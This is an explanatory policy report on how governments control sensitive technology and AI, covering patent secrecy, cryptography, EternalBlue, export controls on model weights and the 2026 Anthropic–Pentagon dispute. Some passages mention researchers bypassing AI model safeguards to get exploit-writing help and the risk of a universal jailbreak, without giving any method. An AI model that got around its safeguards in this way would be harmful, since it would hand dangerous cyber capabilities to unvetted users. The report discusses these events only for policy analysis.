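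The Atomic Energy Act might still apply to AI in one case, if a commercial model produced a usable nuclear bomb design. The design would seem to be "born secret", or classified from the moment it was created, even though no government had paid for the model.

### From patent application to secrecy order

Suppose the university with the Navy grant applies for a patent on its method for recognizing vehicles in haze. The patent office screens every application against a list of sensitive technologies. Inventors cannot check the current list, but the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that tracks government secrecy, has posted a 1971 edition and a censored 2009 edition on its *Invention Secrecy* page.

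If the method seems sensitive, the patent office sends the application to a defense agency, in this case probably the Navy. The agency decides whether disclosure would harm national security. If it would, the commissioner for patents must issue a secrecy order, according to a patent office notice in the Federal Register (2025).

The mildest type of secrecy order restricts exports but lets the university discuss the invention for legitimate business purposes. A stricter type applies to classified inventions and requires secure storage. The third type covers other sensitive inventions and forbids disclosure without permission.

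While the secrecy order lasts, the patent office will not publish the application or grant the patent, even if the invention qualifies. Anyone who knowingly breaks the order risks two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and the university could lose both the patent and its claim to compensation. A peacetime order expires after a year, but the office must renew it whenever the agency finds that the national interest still requires secrecy. The law sets no limit on renewals.

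The university can petition the patent office to lift the secrecy order and then appeal within the government. The patent attorney Hansen (2026) writes in *Your patent sucks* that it cannot ask a court to lift the order. In 1980 a U.S. House committee found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate.

A secrecy order would achieve little if the laboratory had already posted its paper online, because the Navy would be hiding a document whose main idea anyone could read.

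The university can claim compensation for its losses and for any government use of the invention. If the two sides cannot agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the university can sue for the rest. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* points out that inventors have to prove they lost customers or investors, even though the order kept them from approaching any. In *Constant v. United States*, a court accepted in 1980 that lost financing and licensing could justify a claim, but after a trial the inventor received nothing because the evidence of damage was speculative.

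The House committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real". In December 2015 the Air Force agreed to pay $63,000 to Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, two Michigan inventors who had sued over a secrecy order. In *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret* (2016), a Bloomberg article that Financial Advisor republished, Joshua Brustein describes this as a rare payment to private inventors in the law's 65-year history.

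### How many inventions are secret

The number of new orders rose almost eightfold between fiscal 2020 and 2024, according to patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*:

| Fiscal year | New orders | New orders on private inventors | Orders in effect at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6,057 |
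| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 6,471 |

Hansen reports 6,543 secrecy orders in effect in fiscal 2025 and 18 new ones on private inventors. The Federation calls orders on private inventors "John Doe" orders and considers them constitutionally suspect because they restrain the speech of private citizens and businesses in advance. They made up 76 of the 674 new orders from 2020 to 2024, or about 11 percent.

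The Navy and Air Force requested 281 of the 356 new secrecy orders in 2024. Orders on classified inventions rose from 8 to 94 that year, not counting those of foreign origin. The figures do not include a reason for the increase.

They also do not separate AI from other technologies. *Breaking Silence* (Rehan, 2026) asserts that AI patents are entering the system, but the book's promotional page gives no count and identifies no case. Such cases are probably rare, because AI companies protect their training methods and weights mainly as trade secrets. A secrecy order can cover only an invention that somebody has tried to patent, so a company can avoid one by not applying.

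### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

The best evidence on what secrecy orders achieve comes from the Second World War, when the government used them much more widely. It imposed them on about 11,200 patent applications, or roughly one in 25, covering subjects from radar to synthetic rubber. The economist Daniel Gross studied the results in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022), using archival lists that identified 8,475 of these applications. The patent office had granted patents on 6,353 of them by 1979. Gross left out the atomic bomb project because its patents stayed secret much longer.

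Officials had picked the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would have been misleading. Gross therefore compared each year's secret patents with ordinary patents from the same field and year, and then checked whether the gap depended on how long the secrecy had lasted. The length varied because the government lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once, in November 1945. By then, an invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years, and one from early 1945 for only months.

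Secrecy slowed follow-on invention for companies without contracts from the government's wartime research office. Their secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited by later patents than those from 1940. The difference was largest for citing patents filed three or four years after the secret one and then faded, which suggests that secrecy delayed later inventions but didn't permanently prevent them. Gross found no such effect for the research office's contractors. They could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers, which may have allowed follow-on work to continue.

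Companies with many secret applications in a field were also more likely to stop patenting there, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those without government research contracts. Some companies may have kept inventing without applying for patents, though Gross thinks the small companies' response suggests they did less research.

To test whether the orders had kept the inventions out of view, Gross took 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents and tracked them in the text of other patents and in Google's scanned books. Until 1945, stems from secret patents were no more common than stems from other patents, but their use jumped once the orders ended. Du Pont's product catalogs fit this pattern. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but the gap with terms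 from other patents had closed by 1949.

The word counts from American books are good evidence that the public did not learn about the inventions, but weaker evidence that foreign governments did not. Soviet spies obtained the design of the plutonium bomb during the same war, and word counts could not have revealed that. Classification and wartime censorship also kept technical terms out of print, so the secrecy orders only partly explain their absence.

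### The dispute over cryptography

In the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, tried to control research that it had neither funded nor performed. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others could tap. The NSA accepted that they had used no classified material, but according to its internal history, it still "regarded the [Diffie-Hellman] technique as classified" (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014).

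In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the engineering association that had published Hellman's work that it might be breaking arms export law. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, denied that the agency was behind the letter. At a conference that October, Hellman presented two students' papers for them because Stanford's lawyer thought the university would find it harder to defend students in court, but nobody was prosecuted.

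In 1978 the government also imposed secrecy orders on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, and on a cheap voice scrambler that three Seattle engineers planned to sell. Both orders caused an outcry, and the government lifted them before the end of the year.

Inman then sought a law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, but the NSA's history describes the bill as "dead on arrival". That left voluntary cooperation. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary.

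Under the system they proposed, authors could send a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency could ask for changes, cuts or a delay and would explain its reasons as far as it could. Authors who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals could also ignore the advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

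The system held back very little. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, reaching an agreement with the authors in both cases (Wallerstein 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*). The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper could reach a journal before NSA reviewers understood it.

The National Science Foundation had earlier sent the NSA grant proposals on cryptography, including one from Ron Rivest of MIT. Rivest used the grant to help develop RSA, which became one of the most widely used encryption methods. According to the NSA's history, his proposal was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". If the NSA's code breakers could not recognize the danger in a cryptography proposal, an ordinary program manager is unlikely to recognize it in an AI proposal.

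Authors used the review system for about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. As computers spread, businesses needed their own encryption, and the field grew beyond the small group of researchers who had been willing to consult the NSA.

Wallerstein had warned that the system might not suit other fields. At the time, a few dozen cryptography researchers published fewer than 100 papers a year, and one agency understood the subject thoroughly. AI researchers publish tens of thousands of papers a year, so the government could not review them in the same way.

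Reviewing the most capable AI models before release is more practical, because only a few companies build them. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House completed a framework for voluntary government evaluation of AI models in August 2026, but would not disclose its contents or who had seen them. The cryptographers knew the terms of their voluntary review, but the AI framework was still unpublished in October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered.

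The NSA's fears about open cryptography were exaggerated. Inman said foreign governments and companies adopted strong encryption more slowly than expected, so the agency lost less intelligence than it had predicted. He also came to share Hellman's concern about weak commercial security, citing the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter. Looking back, Inman said his priority would have been to get encryption to companies quickly.

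### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The NSA had much stronger legal control over its own hacking tools, but it lost one of the most powerful, EternalBlue. The tool exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files, and let an attacker take over a machine without its user clicking anything. The *Washington Post* reported that the NSA used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw.

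In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The agency reportedly warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. In April the group published EternalBlue, one of the stolen tools. On May 12 attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files for ransom. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital and other health service trusts. The United States later blamed North Korea. In June, Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in NotPetya, an attack that caused an estimated $10 billion in damage.

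EternalBlue was the kind of information that classification covers. The government had made it, and its users had clearances and faced prison for leaking it. The secrecy seems to have worked for years, during which the NSA used the tool to gain intelligence. But once the tool was public, the agency had lost all four powers of control. The government has never publicly explained how the Shadow Brokers obtained it.

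Using a secret tool can also reveal it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had used versions of other NSA tools since March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec suspected that the group had copied them from an NSA attack on the group's computers.

Until the NSA warned Microsoft, the agency's secrecy also left everyone else exposed to anyone who found or stole the same tool. EternalBlue did not work on computers with Microsoft's patch, which limited the damage. Stolen model weights would be harder to deal with. Companies could patch each flaw that a stolen hacking model found, but the model could keep looking for more. Updating other software would not stop a stolen drone model from recognizing trucks.

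### When secrecy is worth its cost

Gross's results support the objection that secrecy prevents useful follow-on work. But Steven Aftergood, who tracked secrecy orders for the Federation of American Scientists, told Bloomberg that most inventions released from secrecy are ordinary. Today's orders are also rare. From 2005 to 2015, the patent office issued 1,171 of them on 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000. The cost to the economy is therefore probably small, though an inventor can still lose a business. The cost would grow if the government used secrecy as widely as it did in the war, and Gross's study suggests that small companies would suffer most.

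Secrecy can also hide mistakes. In 1993 the government proposed putting an NSA-designed encryption chip, Clipper, in telephones, with a way for police to listen in. It let five outside experts examine the classified encryption method, and they found it sound. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, tested a device that used the system and found a way to defeat the police access. The experts' report had covered the encryption method, but the flaw was in another part of the system. Cleared reviewers can reduce this problem, but they check only what they are asked to check. An AI model is harder to review than an encryption method because its failures often appear only when many people use it in ways its developers did not expect.

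The hardest objection to secrecy in AI is that other researchers may rediscover what is hidden. Researchers at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974. They called it "non-secret encryption", according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. GCHQ kept its work secret until 1997, but the Stanford and MIT teams had published the same ideas by 1978. Secrecy delayed the spread of the ideas by a few years at most, and the British researchers went without public credit for more than two decades. A few years can matter in a war. But AI laboratories often work on the same problems at once, as Stanford and Berkeley did with image generation, so hiding one team's method may delay others by only months.

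Secrecy has worked best when few people held the capability, the government could keep it on its own premises, and outsiders were unlikely to discover it themselves. It has also worked when the government needed only a few years, as with the wartime patents. A model trained on secret intelligence reports could meet these conditions while it stays in a guarded data center, because outsiders do not have the reports. The haze method could not meet them, because other laboratories study the same problem and its inventors want to publish. The Army's drone model might meet them during testing, but each drone that crosses the front line carries a copy the enemy could capture.

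## Export controls and investment screening

The government can classify only information it owns or controls, but export controls also apply to technology in private hands. A company that built a product entirely with its own money may still need a license to send it abroad. Investment screening covers foreigners who gain technology by buying all or part of a company, and in Britain it also covers licenses to use technology.

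### The two US lists

The State Department's US Munitions List covers items designed for military use, such as missiles, targeting systems and the software for them. Exporters need a license to send these to almost any country. The Commerce Control List covers dual-use items such as advanced chips and thermal cameras. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a license for some of these exports, depending on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. Exporters can usually ship a product on neither list without a license, unless the buyer is blacklisted, is in an embargoed country or plans to use it in certain weapons.

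The export control lists normally apply no matter who paid for the technology. But a few entries on the Munitions List cover aircraft and electronics that are still in development if the Defense Department is funding them. These entries don't apply if the contract identifies the item as intended for both civil and military use. A contracting officer can therefore determine which list covers the result by adding a sentence to the contract at the start of a project.

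A license gives officials three of the four powers of control. They learn who the buyer is, can forbid particular uses, and can require the buyer to ask permission before passing the item on. They lack the fourth, the power to recover a copy after export.

Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export (a "deemed export"), though this rule doesn't apply to permanent residents. In 2009, a judge sentenced J. Reece Roth, a retired professor at the University of Tennessee, to four years in prison for breaking the Munitions List version of the rule. Roth had worked on an Air Force project to control drones in flight with electrically charged gas, and gave two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to its technical data. The case probably made other professors more careful, but it came after the students had worked with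 the data.

The Commerce rules exempt published work. Anyone may send unclassified information or software abroad if its owner has made it available to the public and lets people pass it on. Posting it on an open website is enough. The State Department has a similar but narrower exemption, and a company that posts military technical data without approval can break the law.

### One model, private and posted

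Suppose the company that built the Army's drone model wants to sell it abroad, and the Army's contract describes the model as both civil and military. The model is probably on neither export control list, because Commerce has no entry for software that recognizes trucks. The company could keep the weights private and sell copies, or post the weights for anyone to download.

| | Weights kept private | Weights posted openly |
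|---|---|---|
| Do the Commerce rules apply? | Yes | No |
| A French mapping firm wants a copy | No license needed | No license needed |
| A Chinese maker of long-range drones wants a copy | License needed, if the company knows what the copy is for | No license needed |
| A blacklisted Chinese university wants a copy | License needed | No license needed |
| Can officials set conditions on use? | Yes, when a license is needed | No |

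The company could therefore commit a crime by emailing the weights to one drone maker in China, but not by publishing them for anyone to download. The exemption protects scientists and spares officials from policing copies they could never collect. But it also lets a company end Commerce's control over a model by publishing it. If the model were on the Munitions List, the company would need approval before posting it.

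### Two AI controls that faded away

In January 2020 the U.S. Commerce Department began requiring a license to export one kind of AI software to any country except Canada. The software trained neural networks to find objects in satellite images and other mapping data. The control applied only to programs that let a user mark examples of an object on screen, adjusted the examples for scale, color and rotation, trained a network on them, and used the network to find the object in new images. A developer could avoid the control by leaving out any one of these features. The control also seems not to have covered trained detectors sold on their own, which a foreign military would want most.

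Commerce put the software in 0Y521, a temporary category for items it wants to restrict before it has written a permanent entry. These controls lapse after a year unless Commerce renews them. It renewed this one in 2021 and 2022 but doesn't appear to have made it permanent. License decisions are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the control stopped any sales. The cost to American companies was probably small because few products met the definition.

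In January 2025, the Biden administration tried a much broader control, the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licenses to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Few defense-funded models would have come close to that threshold. The $5 million spent on training the Army's drone model would have bought only a few percent of that computing at 2025 prices.

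The rule also covered weights that foreign companies produced with American chips, but it exempted open models because officials thought their benefits outweighed the risks, according to Caixin Global (2025). The threshold would have risen as open models improved, so that companies wouldn't need a license for a private model weaker than one anybody could download.

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It also said it would rescind the rule but did not do so that year. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect a year later, and that Commerce should have submitted its non-enforcement policy to Congress. Commerce removed the entry for model weights on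 November 19, 2026. The control was never enforced in the 22 months it existed, so it is unlikely to have stopped a transfer.

### The order to Anthropic

In June 2026 Commerce restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without using either list. It sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a license for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The letter to Anthropic covered access by any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

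The government acted after an American company reportedly warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. With the safeguards bypassed, users could get help finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other AI models. It couldn't check every user's nationality at short notice, so it shut both models off for everyone on June 12.

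Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order's legal basis novel. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had said that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

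On June 26 Commerce let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it dropped the license requirement for both Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) quotes Commerce's letter, which included deemed exports among the transfers that no longer needed a license.

For up to 18 days, the order stopped foreigners from using the models. But it also cut off American customers, most of whom posed no danger. It worked only because Anthropic kept the weights on its own servers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that once a developer has published a model's weights, export controls can work only at certain chokepoints.

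### The rules at the end of 2026

Chips are an obvious point of control because a company cannot download them. The November rule that removed the entry for weights also tightened controls on chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license if they know that advanced chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is the computing power of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centers already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. Sellers also need licenses to ship advanced chips to most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that the chips will end up in China.

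These rules can make it harder for a Chinese company to train its own large model. They do much less to restrict a small defense-funded model, which can run on ordinary hardware. The Commerce list currently has no entry for model weights. A company with private weights still has to check who the buyer is and how they will use the weights, as in the drone example, and Commerce can still send the company a letter requiring a license.

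Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish a technical threshold in the 0Y521 category, where it put the imagery software in 2020. Developers would then know in advance which models worry the government. The administration's voluntary framework for evaluating models has not cleared this up. In October, Conner listed questions the framework left open, including whether participating companies may share their models with foreign governments.

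### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to its export control catalog. It would ban exports of 14 and require licenses for the other 26. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the bans cover AI agents that serve national defense and the core technology of large models trained on "national key sensitive data". China would therefore control some models because of the data used to train them. The United States has no equivalent rule for unclassified models, so a U.S. company that trained a detector on the Army's footage could sell it abroad more easily than a Chinese company in the same position.

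China's draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it also exempts API access but covers the deployment of restricted models overseas. The draft is the opposite of the order to Anthropic on this point. A foreign customer could use a restricted Chinese model over the internet, but the developer would need permission to install it on a server abroad.

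China's exemption for public work also does not cover a new model before its release, because the model is not yet public. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies must register immediately, even for exports already under way. Six days after the draft appeared, an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release their models openly and license them abroad (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). An American developer does not normally have to register before posting weights.

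The draft is too recent to show results, but an earlier change to the catalog had a clear effect. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added recommendation algorithms to the catalog. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to sell the algorithm that chooses TikTok's videos. The threat of refusal held up a sale for years, which shows that this kind of control can work when a company has kept its code private and does not want to defy its government.

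### Encryption

The AI controls have been too brief or too new to show the effects of a long restriction. Encryption is a better test because the United States restricted its export throughout the 1990s. Encryption was then on the Munitions List alongside tanks and missiles. Companies could easily get permission to export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were 40 bits or shorter.

Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 computers. The American version of Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys, which would have taken the same computers about 10^23 years to find. Netscape had to give most foreign customers the 40-bit version.

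The controls failed to contain software that people wanted to give away. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years but brought no charges. Under the published-work exemption, the State Department let people export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which contained printed source code, but in 1994 it refused to let the engineer Philip Karn export a disk with the same code. PGP's developers later printed their program as a set of books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild it.

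Controls on commercial products had more effect. They kept strong encryption out of most American software sold abroad for most of a decade, and intelligence agencies presumably read messages they would otherwise have missed. But foreign companies filled some of the gap. A 1999 study at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The National Research Council estimated in 1996 that the controls cost American companies at least a few hundred million dollars a year. Some companies sold the weak export version at home to avoid maintaining two products, so the controls also left Americans less secure.

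The government relaxed its controls on encryption exports in stages. It moved commercial encryption to the Commerce list in 1996 and, in January 2000, allowed companies to export most products after a one-time review. Lobbying by the software industry and the growth of online shopping probably mattered most, but the government was also losing in court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, had argued that source code is speech and that the license requirement violated the First Amendment. A federal appeals panel agreed in May 1999. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government issued the new rules before the court could decide.

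The First Amendment argument in Bernstein's case could also come up over AI. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. Bernstein's case is only a partial guide because it's about source code, which programmers read to exchange ideas, and nobody can read a file of weights that way.

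Encryption is still on the Commerce list. Most companies can now either classify their own products and report to the government or wait 30 days for a review. Some sales to foreign governments still require a license. Developers of open-source encryption usually don't need to do anything.

The weakened products still created security risks 15 years after the government lifted most of the export limits that had made them necessary. In 2015, researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, which tricked a browser and a website into using the old export-grade encryption. More than a third of the secure websites that browsers trusted were vulnerable at the time.

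### Screening foreign investors

A foreign company that cannot buy a technology can try to buy the company that owns it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, reviews such deals for security risks. It can demand changes, and the president can block a deal or order the buyer to sell what it acquired. CFIUS can also review completed deals that were never submitted to it.

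Until 2018, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States could review only deals that gave a foreign investor control of an American business, so small stakes generally fell outside its authority. The *New York Times* reported in 2017 that Neurala, a Boston startup that had worked on AI for Air Force robots, had taken money from a Chinese fund backed by a state-run company. Neurala had sought funding from the US military and got little response. It said the investor could not see its source code, but the Pentagon worried about such investments.

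Congress closed much of that gap in 2018. CFIUS can now review a minority investment in a company with "critical technology" if the investor would get a board seat, technical information or a say in important decisions. For some of these deals, the company must notify CFIUS in advance. However, critical technology mostly means items on the export control lists. A startup whose only product is the Army's drone model might not have to notify anyone, because the model is on neither list. CFIUS could still review a sale of the whole company if it learned of the sale.

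DARPA funded research at the University of California, Berkeley, on exoskeletons, which are robotic frames that help people walk and carry loads. Engineers who worked on it founded Ekso Bionics, which sells exoskeletons for medical rehabilitation and licensed a military design to Lockheed Martin. In January 2019, Ekso agreed to a joint venture with Chinese investors to manufacture its products in China. CFIUS concluded that it couldn't resolve the national security risks and in 2020 required Ekso to end its role in the venture.

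The CFIUS decision stopped a transfer that DARPA could not have blocked through its patent rights, and the venture did not resume elsewhere. But Ekso, a small company that was losing money, gave up a factory and a route into the Chinese market. CFIUS also acted more than a year after the agreement, too late to take back anything the Chinese partners had already learned.

### The Manchester license

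Britain can block a license even when no company is being sold. The National Security and Investment Act, which took effect in January 2022, lets ministers review deals for intellectual property as well as businesses. The government first used the act to block a deal in July 2022, when it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 vision sensors to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology.

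An ordinary camera sends every image to a separate processor. In the Manchester sensors, each pixel has its own small processor, so the chip can pick out edges or movement and send only the result. This saves time and power, which makes the design attractive for small robots and drones. The government's reason was that the technology could help build defense capabilities that might threaten national security.

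The order stopped the transfer before it happened, and it has no end date. The cost fell mainly on the university, which lost the income from one license but could still look for another customer. The researchers had been publishing papers about the sensors for years, and the Beijing company could read those papers. It therefore probably lost the detailed chip designs, the legal right to use them and the university's help. These matter a great deal for a chip, but a similar order would achieve much less for an AI method if the researchers had also posted their code.

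An American official might not have been able to do the same. In 2018 Congress considered letting CFIUS review some transfers of intellectual property to foreign companies, but it dropped the idea after large technology companies objected, and left such transfers to export controls. So if the university licensed its haze method to a Beijing firm, the government could intervene only if an export rule covered the method, the firm or the intended use.

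### Israel's shorter list

Israel's defense ministry licenses exports of spyware and other cyber tools, and has limited the countries where companies can sell them. In November 2021 the Israeli newspaper *Calcalist* reported that the ministry had cut the number of eligible countries from 102 to 37, mostly Western democracies. Mexico, Morocco, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were among those removed. The cut followed months of reports that governments had used NSO Group's Pegasus spyware against journalists and activists.

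Israeli companies lost many of their highest-paying customers. In August 2022 NSO cut about 100 of its 700 jobs and said it would focus on NATO countries. The shorter list was only partly responsible. Three weeks before the *Calcalist* report, the United States had put NSO on a trade blacklist, which made it harder for the company to buy American technology and raise money.

The list probably did stop some new sales from Israel, but governments could buy elsewhere. Intellexa, a spyware group founded by a former Israeli intelligence officer, sold its Predator spyware through companies in Greece and other European countries. Some Israeli researchers moved to Barcelona and started or joined companies there. Israel has much less say over what they build. The same is true of the Unit 8200 veterans whom DarkMatter hired to work in Cyprus.

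## Who holds control once a company has the capability

Governments can stop particular deals through export controls and investment screening, but the company that holds a capability makes most of the other decisions, such as which customers to accept, what they may do with the product and when to release a stronger version.

The Army's best chance to influence the drone model comes before it signs the contract. After that, it is one customer among several, and the company decides whether to build a second version. The government had no such early influence over a model like Claude, which Anthropic developed with private money.

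### What the company can do

A company can write limits into its terms of use, run the model on its own servers, release it in stages or refuse to sell it. Anthropic combined several of these methods to restrict Claude Mythos Preview because the model is so good at finding software flaws.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave a select group of defenders access to the model for cybersecurity work. Anthropic had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access too, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

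In June the company released the next version under two names. Glasswing participants got Mythos 5, which had few safeguards, and the public got Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stricter ones. Uren (2026) explains in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* that Fable passed requests about cybersecurity, chemistry and biology to a weaker model. Anthropic also kept all data sent to either model for 30 days, partly to detect attempts to get around the safeguards.

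This kind of release is only as secure as its safeguards. A universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats all of them, would have given every Fable customer Mythos's abilities. British government testers hadn't found one in more than 1,000 hours, but Anthropic conceded that probably nobody could rule one out.

A company loses most of these powers when the model runs on someone else's computers. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security customers, shows the difference:

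| Power | Public Claude, offered as a service | Claude Gov, on military systems |
|---|---|---|
| Know who uses it and how | Anthropic can monitor use | Anthropic cannot see the prompts |
| Set conditions on use | By contract, with safeguards that can intervene | By contract only |
| Stop further transfer | Customers never receive the weights | The department and its contractors have to guard them |
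| Withdraw it | Anthropic can cut off access | Anthropic can only decline to supply the next version |

By supplying the military in this way, Anthropic left itself with a contract but little means of enforcing it, much like an agency that lets a contractor keep the model weights.

### What the state can do

Only threatening to take its own business elsewhere gives the government limited power over a successful AI company. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Defense Department was worth up to $200 million over two years. The government can do far more damage by restricting what government contractors buy. After the department moved against Anthropic, the company gave a court evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

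Contract clauses can give the government rights it lacks by default, but the company has to agree to them. Regulation doesn't need the company's agreement and can bind all its competitors too, but Congress is slow to pass laws. For autonomous weapons, the Defense Department's main rule is its own directive, which it can rewrite without Congress.

The government can also use compulsory powers quickly against a single company. An official told Axios that the administration had asked Anthropic to delay its two June models and that Anthropic had declined. After their release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials that users might be able to jailbreak them. By the next evening, the Commerce Department had imposed the export restrictions that led Anthropic to shut both models off. Uren argues that formally assessing new models and their safeguards would be better than relying on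 phone calls from Jassy.

### Two limits on military use

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over contract terms and came to test the government's compulsory powers. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work. By January 2026 the company's terms allowed the department to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person's decision.

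In fall 2025 the Defense Department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on a new military AI platform. The department told the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do. He also offered repeatedly to help the department switch to another supplier.

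On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Around that time, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the military's use of Claude in a sensitive operation. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

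Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would ban Claude as a danger by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, or he might treat Claude as a necessity and invoke the Defense Production Act. That 1950 law lets the president direct private industry for national defense, and Hegseth could use it to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

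Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received the notice on March 4. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here." Within days the department ordered its offices to remove Claude in the next 180 days.

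### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court:

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
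| Contracts it can affect | Defense Department | Potentially the whole federal government |
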